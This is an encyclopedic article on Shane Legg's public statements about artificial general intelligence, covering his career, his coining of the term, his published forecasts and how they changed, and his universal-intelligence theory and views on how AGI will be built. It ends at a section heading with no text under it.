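# Shane Legg's public views on artificial general intelligence, from vetta.org to Google DeepMind

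## Legg's career and the record of what he said in public

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand and one of the three founders of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. Since 2023 he has been Chief AGI Scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg suggested the name, and he was forecasting AGI's arrival when most researchers would not discuss the subject. Until the end of 2011 he posted his forecasts and his worries about the dangers on his personal blog, vetta.org. He published very little of that kind for about a decade afterwards, and in 2023 he began giving interviews again. The early statements are dated and many can still be read, so they can be compared with his later ones and with what has happened since.

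### From software to DeepMind

Legg finished his first degree at the University of Waikato in 1996 and wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, according to a biography from USI, the Swiss university in Lugano that later gave him his doctorate. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies specialising in AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a seminar he gave, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). One of his employers was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the start-up Webmind. In those years Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil's book of predictions about computing, and got from it a date for human-level AI. He told TIME in September 2023 that he took the date seriously enough to go back to university.

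He started the doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimally intelligent agent that no real computer could run in full. The thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won Legg a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation that wanted researchers to work out how to make advanced AI provably safe before anyone built it. After a postdoctoral position in finance at Lugano, he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he worked under Peter Dayan.

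Legg met Demis Hassabis, another researcher at the college, in London in 2009. In 2010 the two of them and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, founded DeepMind. Its stated mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg became chief scientist. By January 2017 the company had about 400 staff, and he spent much of his time hiring and deciding where research should go next. He also led its work on AI safety. These details are from a Business Insider profile by Sam Shead, condensed in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. In 2019 Legg recruited his old supervisor Hutter. He has held his present title since April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory.

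### Where the term "AGI" came from

Legg and Goertzel have both told the story of how the term was coined, and their accounts agree on the main points. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better title. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. He objected to Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", because it implied that existing systems were weak, which he thought was unfair to a chess computer like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book was published under Legg's title, and Goertzel then spread the term.

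Legg told the mathematician Hannah Fry in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that he had meant "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field of study. AI programs at the time typically did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and he wanted a term for the older ambition of a machine that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, which turned the name of a field into the name of a kind of machine that nobody had defined. He told Fry that perhaps he should have defined it at the start.

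The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase before Legg or Goertzel, in a 1997 paper on future technology and security, but they learned of this only some years later. Gubrud's definition covered systems that could take over industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence, and Legg considers it close in flavour to his own. The page for *The road to AGI*, a 2022 DeepMind podcast episode, introduces Legg as the man who coined the phrase, though "reinvented" would be more accurate.

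His definition of AGI has also changed, which matters for anyone checking his forecasts. He described it to Fry as a machine that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", and added that failing at any one of them would disqualify it. He calls this minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional feats such as a new theory in physics. In an earlier post on X, he had required "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", which sets a higher bar on each task but allows a few exceptions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *no virginia agi is not imminent* that the post had shifted the goalposts from a definition he and Legg had discussed publicly the year before.

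### The early record

The best source for Legg's early views is his own blog, where he reviewed his predictions around the turn of each year. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) is a good example, both chatty ("Ha ha, told you so!") and quite technical. He begins with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years, then describes what he had learned about the brain during the year at Gatsby, and ends with a forecast for human-level AI, stated as a probability distribution.

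The comments under the post are nearly as useful as the post itself, because they show where Legg's opinions came from, which his posts often leave out. Legg answered his readers eleven times. Carl Shulman, who has written a good deal on AI risk, pressed him on why other well-informed people would not share such a confident forecast. Another reader asked what to read, and Legg gave a list that ranged from Dayan's papers on dopamine to a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by rewarding the results of their actions.

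Much of the blog now survives in archived copies and in other people's quotations. The writer Gwern Branwen keeps a copy of the 2009 post on his website. When the link to a graph of the forecast broke, a reader named Tim Tyler posted his backup on his own site. A comment on the forum LessWrong quotes the prediction post of 31 December 2011, the last of the series. Quotations like this preserve only the lines someone chose to copy, without the surrounding discussion.

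Legg also gave a free two-hour public talk at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009, for the UK Transhumanist Association. According to The Lecture List's announcement, *Machine super intelligence*, the programme began with definitions of intelligence, moved on to AIXI and the brain, and closed with the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" The Oxford seminar, on 10 March 2010, was about what AI designers could learn from the architecture of the brain. The announcements of these talks give his topics but little of his arguments.

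The other main source is an interview from June 2011. Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum that often discusses rationality and AI risk, was emailing researchers to find out how seriously academics took the dangers of AI. His other respondents included the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Legg answered eight questions about when advanced AI might arrive, the chance of disaster, how fast a machine might improve itself, and whether safety work should come first. He replied in writing, so the wording is his own. Kruel wrote the questions, though, and Legg's answers on risk depend on some odd definitions in them: "negative" consequences meant human extinction, and "extremely negative" ones meant human suffering.

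Kruel introduced Legg as a theorist who had worked with Hutter and did not mention DeepMind, which was then about seven months old. Legg kept writing publicly for more than a year after founding the company.

### Did he fall silent?

Between 2012 and 2022 Legg did appear in public, though seldom at length:

- **January 2015.** He signed an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, along with Hassabis and Suleyman. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted more than 70 signatories.
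- **February 2015.** He was one of the many authors of DeepMind's paper in *Nature* on a program that learned to play Atari video games.
- **January 2017.** Business Insider profiled him. Legg's own words in the NZEDGE digest are from the 2011 LessWrong interview.
- **June 2017 to November 2018.** He co-wrote several papers on AI safety, among them *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.
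- **July 2018.** All three DeepMind founders signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.
- **October 2020.** *MIT Technology Review* quoted him on how the term AGI arose.
- **February 2022.** He talked to Fry about AGI on DeepMind's own podcast.

Legg kept publishing research and signing public appeals, so "silent" is too strong. He largely stopped writing in the first person about when he expected human-level AI and how much it worried him. A signature on a joint letter shows agreement with someone else's text, and a paper with many authors is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks. The gap in his own public estimates lasted about ten years, from his last prediction post to the 2022 episode in which he gave Fry a date. That is a little shorter than it looks from his 2023 interviews.

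Inside the company, Legg spoke openly about AGI. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what risks it might carry, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", he said, and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Legg also started an internal AGI community, which by September 2023 had around 600 members, about a quarter of DeepMind's employees. It had its own messaging channel and held meetings where members presented ideas or listened to outside speakers.

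Legg has described one pressure that may help explain the difference between inside and outside. In a reply under the 2009 post, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and kept the term out of their papers for fear that other academics would label them cranks, and that they were too busy to argue online. In remarks transcribed in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), he recalled that around 2010 the whole idea was "lunatic fringe" and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, though some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

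The stigma does not explain very well when Legg went quiet, because he blogged under his own name when it was at its worst and stopped as it was beginning to lift. Company confidentiality fits the dates better, since he would have had reasons to be careful about what he published as a start-up founder and later as a Google executive. This is conjecture, because TIME and NZEDGE both report his low profile but neither attributes it to a company rule. The founders may also have divided the work and left the public role to Hassabis, or Legg may have been acting on a concern he had raised with Kruel in 2011, that wider alarm about AI might set off an arms race. Nothing he has said in the interviews and posts described here shows which explanation is right.

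### The return, from 2023

His public appearances became much more frequent in 2023:

- **May 2023.** Legg signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The list of signatories gives his new title.
- **September 2023.** TIME published its profile, based on an interview.
- **October 2023.** He discussed AGI on stage with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at the TED AI conference. The recording is Legg and Anderson (2023), *The transformative potential of AGI*.
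- **October 2023.** The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at length and published a full transcript.
- **After July 2023.** He posted on X, as Twitter had by then become, the definition of AGI that Marcus disputed.
- **After the 2023 merger.** He spoke at a ceremony at his old university in Lugano, where USI gave him its first Alumni Award.
- **11 December 2025.** Fry interviewed him again, for 48 minutes, on the Google DeepMind podcast. One transcript in circulation is machine-made and turns Mark Gubrud into "Michael Brudd", so exact wording taken from it is less secure than wording from the blog.
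- **16 September 2026.** Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for research and debate on what AGI will mean for society. Legg is its managing editor and wrote the introductory essay with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, reported Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*.

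## When human-level AI will arrive

Since about 2000, Legg has expected human-level AI in the second half of the 2020s. He formed that view after reading Kurzweil's book, but he has given slightly different dates for it. In his December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that 2025 had been his prediction "for the last 10 years". A year later he dated it to 1999, when the book came out, and in October 2023 he remembered forming the view "around 2001".

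In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked Legg how he had arrived at the estimate so early. Legg said he had come to believe Kurzweil's claims that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that as both grow, algorithms that can exploit them become more valuable, so people have a stronger incentive to look for them. Better algorithms then make the computing power and data more valuable, which attracts more investment. Extending the trends, Legg concluded that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then, and AGI to follow eventually.

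That is a good description of how large language models came about, but hindsight may have improved it. In the 2009 post, Legg argues from computing power, neuroscience and new learning algorithms, and does not mention the growth of data. He may well have had the idea in 2001, but there is better evidence for his date than for his original reasons.

### From a single year to a distribution

Until December 2009, Legg gave only a single year, 2025, as his forecast for "roughly human level AGI". That month he tried to be more precise. His most likely year (the mode) was still about 2025, but his expected value (the mean) was 2028, and his 90% region ran from 2018 to 2036. He explained that the mean was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. A year later he described the distribution as log-normal. A log-normal distribution has a long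 tail to the right, so its mode comes before its median (the point of even odds) and its median before its mean.

In June 2011 Kruel asked Legg by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming favourable politics and economics and no wars or disasters. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. That December Legg wrote on his blog that his prediction was "unchanged", and repeated the mean of 2028 and the mode of 2025.

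These are two different forecasts. Legg did not publish a median for his log-normal curve, but the standard formulas supply one. If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, then:

- mode = e^(m − σ²)
- median = e^m
- mean = e^(m + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2010 to the start of 2025 and 2028, Legg's mode is 15 years and his mean is 18. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²). Here that ratio is 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and the median is about 16.9 years, near the end of 2026. If the dates refer to the middle or the end of those years, the median moves to mid-2027 or the end of 2027. On all three readings, a mean of 2028 implies a 50% chance of human-level AI more than a year before the end of 2028.

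The two forecasts differ much more in their tails. The 2009 curve reaches 90% in about mid-2036, whereas Legg gave Kruel 2050 for that point. The three figures he gave Kruel also fit a log-normal curve quite well, but its σ is about 0.65, nearly twice that of the 2009 curve. Legg seems to have remembered 2028 as the centre of his forecast without remembering whether it was the mean or the median. He again treated it as the median in December 2025, when he told Fry that his 50-50 chance by 2028 was on his blog from 2009, though the post gives 2028 as the mean.

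His 90% region of 2018 to 2036 matches the fitted curve better. The shortest interval containing 90% of the curve's probability, one of the intervals statisticians use, runs from 2018 to about 2037. An interval that leaves 5% on each side would run from about 2019 to 2040, which looks like a poor match.

### Was he too confident?

In a comment on the 2009 post, Shulman objected mainly to the width of that region. He argued that if most people of similar ability and knowledge would not put 90% of their probability between 2018 and 2036, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who studied all three.

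Shulman then named someone who did disagree, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that he did not expect Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, to be much help in building AGI, though he had not had much exposure to it. This is a weak answer to Shulman's point, because a low opinion of someone's field may be a reason to discount their forecast but hardly justifies leaving only 10% for everything outside an eighteen-year window. The figures Legg gave Kruel eighteen months later, which put a tenth of the probability after 2050, were much easier to defend.

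Legg's dates for human-level AI were mostly earlier than those of his peers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the answers of 21 people, most of whom worked on AI, at a 2009 conference for AGI researchers. Their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine passing a Turing test, in which it must be taken for a human in conversation, were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The 10% date Legg gave in 2011 was almost the same, but his 50% date was 12 years earlier and his 90% date 25 years earlier. AI Impacts thinks the people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about timing, so most AI researchers presumably differed from Legg even more. When asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding (a typo made it $1 billion on some forms), the respondents moved their dates by only a few years. Legg gave investment a much larger role in his argument.

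### The forecasts since 2022

Legg was slightly more cautious when he returned to the subject in public. He told Fry in the February 2022 episode excerpted in *DeepMind* that he had "always felt" there was about a 50-50 chance of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish". He thought there was some chance of it within a decade, and if not, perhaps within three.

By October 2023 Legg had returned to his 2028 estimate, telling Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by then. He defined AGI much as he later defined minimal AGI. He joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, which suggests that he counts the whole of 2028. When Patel asked what would be the most likely cause of a delay, Legg said he did not know, because all the remaining problems looked solvable to him with some years of research.

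In December 2025, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he gave the same odds and the same year for what he now called minimal AGI. He guessed it would take about two years, but said it might take one or five. He expected full AGI three to six years after that, and within a decade. He had also told the heads of Britain's Russell Group universities that AGI would be here in ten years and that every department should prepare for it.

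Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that he still saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. On 25 November 2026, in posts reproduced on the news aggregator Digg, he put the chance at over 50% "before 2028", and afterwards at about 65%. He had raised the probability and moved the deadline up to a year earlier within ten weeks.

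### Why standing still was a revision

A forecast of this kind should change as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing except that the event has not happened yet. Someone who expects a delivery between noon and six, and is still waiting at five, should no longer give the chance of its arriving by half past five that they gave at noon. The same reasoning applies to Legg's curve. If F(t) is the probability that AGI arrives within t years, and it has not arrived after a years, the chance that it arrives by year b is:

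(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

The 2009 curve puts 63% of its probability before the end of 2028, and 43% had already passed without AGI by December 2025. That leaves 20 of the remaining 57 points, or about a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The last two columns of the table give the same calculation for each of his recent statements, first with the 2009 curve and then with a log-normal curve fitted to the Kruel figures. These percentages are calculated from Legg's published numbers, and he has not given them himself.

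| Date | What Legg said | 2009 curve | June 2011 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 49% | 29% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 35% | 19% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 28% | 15% |
| November 2026 | over 50%, then about 65%, before 2028 | 14% | 7% |

In October 2023, Legg's forecast almost exactly matched what his 2009 curve implied, but the two later diverged. If he had kept to the curve and learned only that AGI had not arrived, by late November 2026 he would have given even odds of AGI by about the middle of 2031. Instead he kept saying 50% by 2028, so something other than the passage of time must have raised his estimate, presumably the progress he was seeing. Fry praised him for having "stayed incredibly consistent", but although his number had not changed, by December 2025 it reflected a considerably more optimistic view of progress than it had two years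 before.

The percentages depend somewhat on how one reads the years. Placing the mode and mean at the middle or end of their years lowers the October 2023 figure in the 2009 column to as little as 44%, and the later figures by at most three points. If "by 2028" meant before 2028 began, the October 2023 and December 2025 figures would fall to 40% and 24%, and the revision would be larger. All the percentages assume that AGI has not arrived, which some people now dispute.

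### Two forecasts that have come due

Legg's main forecast cannot be checked yet, but one of his forecasts about computing power can. In December 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. His graph used LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a computer solves large systems of linear equations. On that test the leading machine in November 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached about 4.4 × 10^17, a little under half of what he had forecast. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. His date was therefore about two years early, which is a good result for a quantity that had grown about 250-fold between his prediction and November 2020. He also thought 10^20 was likely before 2030, which cannot be checked yet.

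The other is from his last prediction post, in December 2011. He expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, learned systems could do each of these things separately, but no well-known system combined them. The usual candidate is Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022. It was a single neural network trained on about 600 tasks, and it could hold a conversation, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not quite match Legg's description, because it did not process sound. If the prediction is read as saying that he would actually see such a system, he missed by more than two years, although a laboratory could arguably have built something like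 Gato in 2019 had it tried.

Kruel also asked Legg what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. At that point, he wrote, "I think we'll be getting close." Something like this has now happened. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments itself. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%.

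### Has it already arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's release in September 2026 the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, speaking personally, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to the release by saying that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Legg disagreed, although he had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did. He told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Constantin (2026) also reported this in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg granted that Astra could do impressive things but did not think it met even OpenAI's own definition, which 凤凰网 gives as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

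Legg's test for AGI, as he described it to Fry, starts with a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and the machine must pass every one. A team of people then gets a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot, and they may look inside the system. If they find one, the machine is not AGI. A machine that beats professors at mathematics can still fail this test if it cannot reliably count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram, one of the weaknesses Legg mentioned in December 2025. Brockman and Huang could therefore be right about how much Astra can do and still be wrong by Legg's definition.

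It is hard to tell whether minimal AGI is the same target as the "roughly human level AGI" of 2009, because Legg did not define the earlier phrase. When Kruel used "human level" in 2011, Legg called it a rather vague term, since any such machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. The word "minimal" suggests a lower bar, particularly now that Legg expects a separate full AGI several years later. Many readers of a blog about the singularity probably imagined something closer to the full version. But "roughly human" is also a natural way to describe what most people can do, and a rule that disqualifies a machine for a single failure is stricter than "roughly". The change looks more like a clarification than a retreat, but it affects how the 2009 forecast should be judged. If minimal AGI was the target and arrives in 2028, the forecast will have been very accurate. If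 the target was full AGI, Legg's estimate puts its arrival between 2031 and 2034, still inside his 90% region but six to nine years after his most likely date.

The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, of which Legg is a director, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is closer to his full AGI than to his minimal one, so combining this definition with the 2028 date from his interviews would overstate what he expects by then.

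### Credit after the fact

Patel told Legg that his old estimate looked accurate, and Fry told her listeners that he had a habit of being right. Such praise deserves some suspicion, because many people published dates for human-level AI in the 2000s and interviewers naturally seek out those whose dates still look plausible. Tim Tyler commented under the 2009 post that his own estimate, from October 2008, gave the same year as Legg's. Legg had also worked out his date from trends he read about in Kurzweil's bestselling book, so his forecast is not fully independent of Kurzweil's.

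Legg deserves more credit than most people whose forecasts turn out to look right. He stated his forecast as a probability distribution, revisited it every year and kept it public, so others can check his record without having to pick one lucky guess out of dozens.

A fairer test is to compare many forecasters over the same period. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the previous eighteen months and included his own forecasts, which had been too slow. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd found that allowing six to eighteen months for what they promised in six would have worked well. Eighteen months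 is too short a period to vindicate a forecast from 2009, but the results are a reason not to dismiss Legg's dates merely because he helps to run an AI company. His own two overdue forecasts were also too early, each by about two years or slightly more.

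## How human-level AI will be built

Legg's predicted dates for human-level AI depended on his view of how people would build it, which began as theory. During his doctorate, he and Hutter collected some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals across many different kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*.

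### Universal intelligence

The formula uses the framework of reinforcement learning. An agent takes an action, its environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to an arbitrary machine. They define an agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

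- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

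The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

A toy example shows how the sum works. Suppose an agent can press "up" or "down", and a correct press in round *k* earns 2^(−k), so a perfect game earns 1. In the Up environment, "up" is always correct. In the Alternate environment, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the correct button is the one the agent did not press in the previous round, and either button is correct in the first round. Suppose also that the shortest programs for Up and Alternate are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32. One agent always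 presses "up", and another alternates between "up" and "down", starting with "up".

| Agent | Reward in Up | Reward in Alternate | Score if Up is simpler | Score if Alternate is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Alternating | 2/3 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.146 |

The alternating agent has the higher unweighted average, but the other agent scores higher when Up is the simpler environment. Swapping the two program lengths, as in the last column, reverses the ranking.

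AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would beat both with a score of 0.148, the highest possible here. Because Up is the simpler environment, AIXI would initially assign it four times the probability of Alternate. It would press "up", which brings a reward in either environment, and then press "up" again. If the second press brought no reward, the environment would have to be Alternate, and AIXI would switch buttons every round from then on.

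The full AIXI does this over all computable environments. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict what will follow from each action, searches through the possible futures, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in general, but researchers had built a cut-down version called MC-AIXI. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, a report on Legg's Birkbeck talk, Wood (2009) writes that MC-AIXI had no built-in tactics but could already learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and simple computer games such as Pac-Man.

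### The reference machine

The reversal in the table is a problem for the theory. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another. In 2007 Legg and Hutter played this down, noting that changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But if each extra bit of complexity halves a weight, a few bits are enough to change the agents' ranking.

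Legg soon gave more weight to the choice of reference machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test that ran agents on randomly generated programs written in a language with only eight symbols. They acknowledged that there is no standard reference machine and that the choice could change the results significantly. They suggested that if testers wanted a complex machine, it should resemble the real world.

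Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI almost certain from the start that departing from some arbitrary routine will end its rewards for ever. AIXI then sticks to the routine and never discovers its mistake, unless it expects almost no reward from the routine. If the measure is defined using a different machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They called the measure "entirely subjective".

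In October 2023 Legg told Patel that the reference machine was a free parameter and "an unresolved part of the whole problem". Since something had to fill the gap, he thought the most natural choice was human intelligence in a human-like environment, because we know it is possible and a machine that matched it would transform the economy. This develops his 2011 suggestion about resembling the real world. It also avoids a more basic objection, raised in 2025. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* accepts judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the way to weight them, and a comparison with people needs no such weighting. However, in choosing a human reference, Legg gave up his original aim of a scale that would work equally well for a person, a fly and a machine unlike either.

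### The plan of 2009

AIXI assumes unlimited computation, so it offers little help in writing a program. Legg looked to the brain for guidance instead. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he argued that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He thought the brain was, at a high level, "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with layered systems for perception and action on top of a system for reinforcement learning.

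Legg considered the reinforcement learning part nearly solved. The brain seemed to use temporal difference learning, in which a learner updates its expectation of future reward as new information arrives. Three versions of the method were still plausible, and he expected the question to be settled in a year or so. He called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful, and guessed that machine learning would provide a substitute within ten years. His candidates included deep belief networks, layered networks that learn to generate data resembling their training examples.

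Much of this happened, though not in the way he described. By 2019 developers had large generative models of sequences, which now do much of what he had assigned to the cortex. But these were transformers, which Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017, and nobody had derived them from the cortex. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on "Levels of AGI" that Legg co-wrote, took the success of transformers as a sign that AGI need not follow brain-like processes. Reinforcement learning did become a standard part of training, as Legg had expected when others were telling him it had nothing to do with AGI. Engineers mostly took their methods from machine learning and did not wait for neuroscientists to settle how the brain works. His remark about computing power holds up less well, since developers have made much of their progress by using vastly more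 of it.

Legg thought less of cognitive science, Tenenbaum's field, which usually seemed "shaky and speculative" to him, "almost like philosophy rather than science". In March 2026 he was the last author of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. This only partly reverses his earlier view, because the paper uses cognitive science to test machines and does not cover how to build them.

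The games milestone Legg gave Kruel in 2011 came from the same way of thinking as his 2009 plan, and DeepMind pursued it directly. Its 2015 Atari program learned 49 games from the pixels on the screen, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so nothing carried over from one to another. GPT-6 Astra, whose results on unfamiliar games come closest to the milestone, instead acquired a broad knowledge of language first and skill at new games later. Legg was right that such a machine would be impressive, but it was a poor early signal, because the public had been using general-purpose chatbots for almost four years by the time GPT-6 Astra came out.

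### After language models

When Patel asked about language models, Legg went back to AIXI. He said a good enough sequence predictor has "solved a lot of the problem already", and adding search and reward to make a general agent is "just sort of another step". Developers have since done roughly that, training models to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to make them reason and act. This part of Legg's early theory best matches later events, though it comes more from his thesis than from the 2009 post, which does not suggest training a model on the world's text.

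He also told Patel what he thought was missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on the next two years. It adapts tests of human intelligence to score OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57.

**Search.** Legg said that language models mostly blended what people had already written, and that real creativity required a search for "hidden gems". His example was Move 37, from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had rated the move unlikely, then found by looking ahead that it was very good. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, supports his view. A language model proposes programs, and the system tests them and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers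 in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are less clear evidence. They try approaches and drop those that fail, but often without a separate search program. Scores for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Legg was right if trial and error inside a model's reasoning counts as search.

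**Memory.** Legg compared a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, with human working memory, and its trained weights with the cortex. He saw no equivalent in models of episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name today and recall it tomorrow. He expected the solution to need new architecture, because learning one fact quickly and learning general patterns slowly are different problems. In December 2025, he suggested to Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that new information could be stored where the model can look it up, then gradually trained back into the model. Chatbots that keep notes about their users already do the first step. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models 0 for storing long-term memories. The adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning between requests is closer to a longer working memory, the workaround Legg had described in 2023. Legg still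 seems right that models lack episodic memory, but whether adding it requires new architecture is an open question.

**Multimodality.** Legg predicted that the next landmark would be models that handle images, sound and video, and that text-only chat would come to seem old-fashioned. Such models became standard, but GPT-5 scored only 4 for vision and 6 for hearing. In December 2025 Legg still listed visual reasoning as a weakness. He said a model could struggle to judge which of two cars at different distances was bigger. Reasoning models were probably the more important landmark of those years. Legg had also called for step-by-step reasoning in the interview where he made his prediction, mainly as a safety method.

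Legg did not expect AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, to lead to AGI. So far he has been right, since the systems people now debate as possible AGI grew out of language models. AlphaGo was just as narrow, but its combination of learning and search has influenced those systems more than AlphaFold has.

### Measuring the distance

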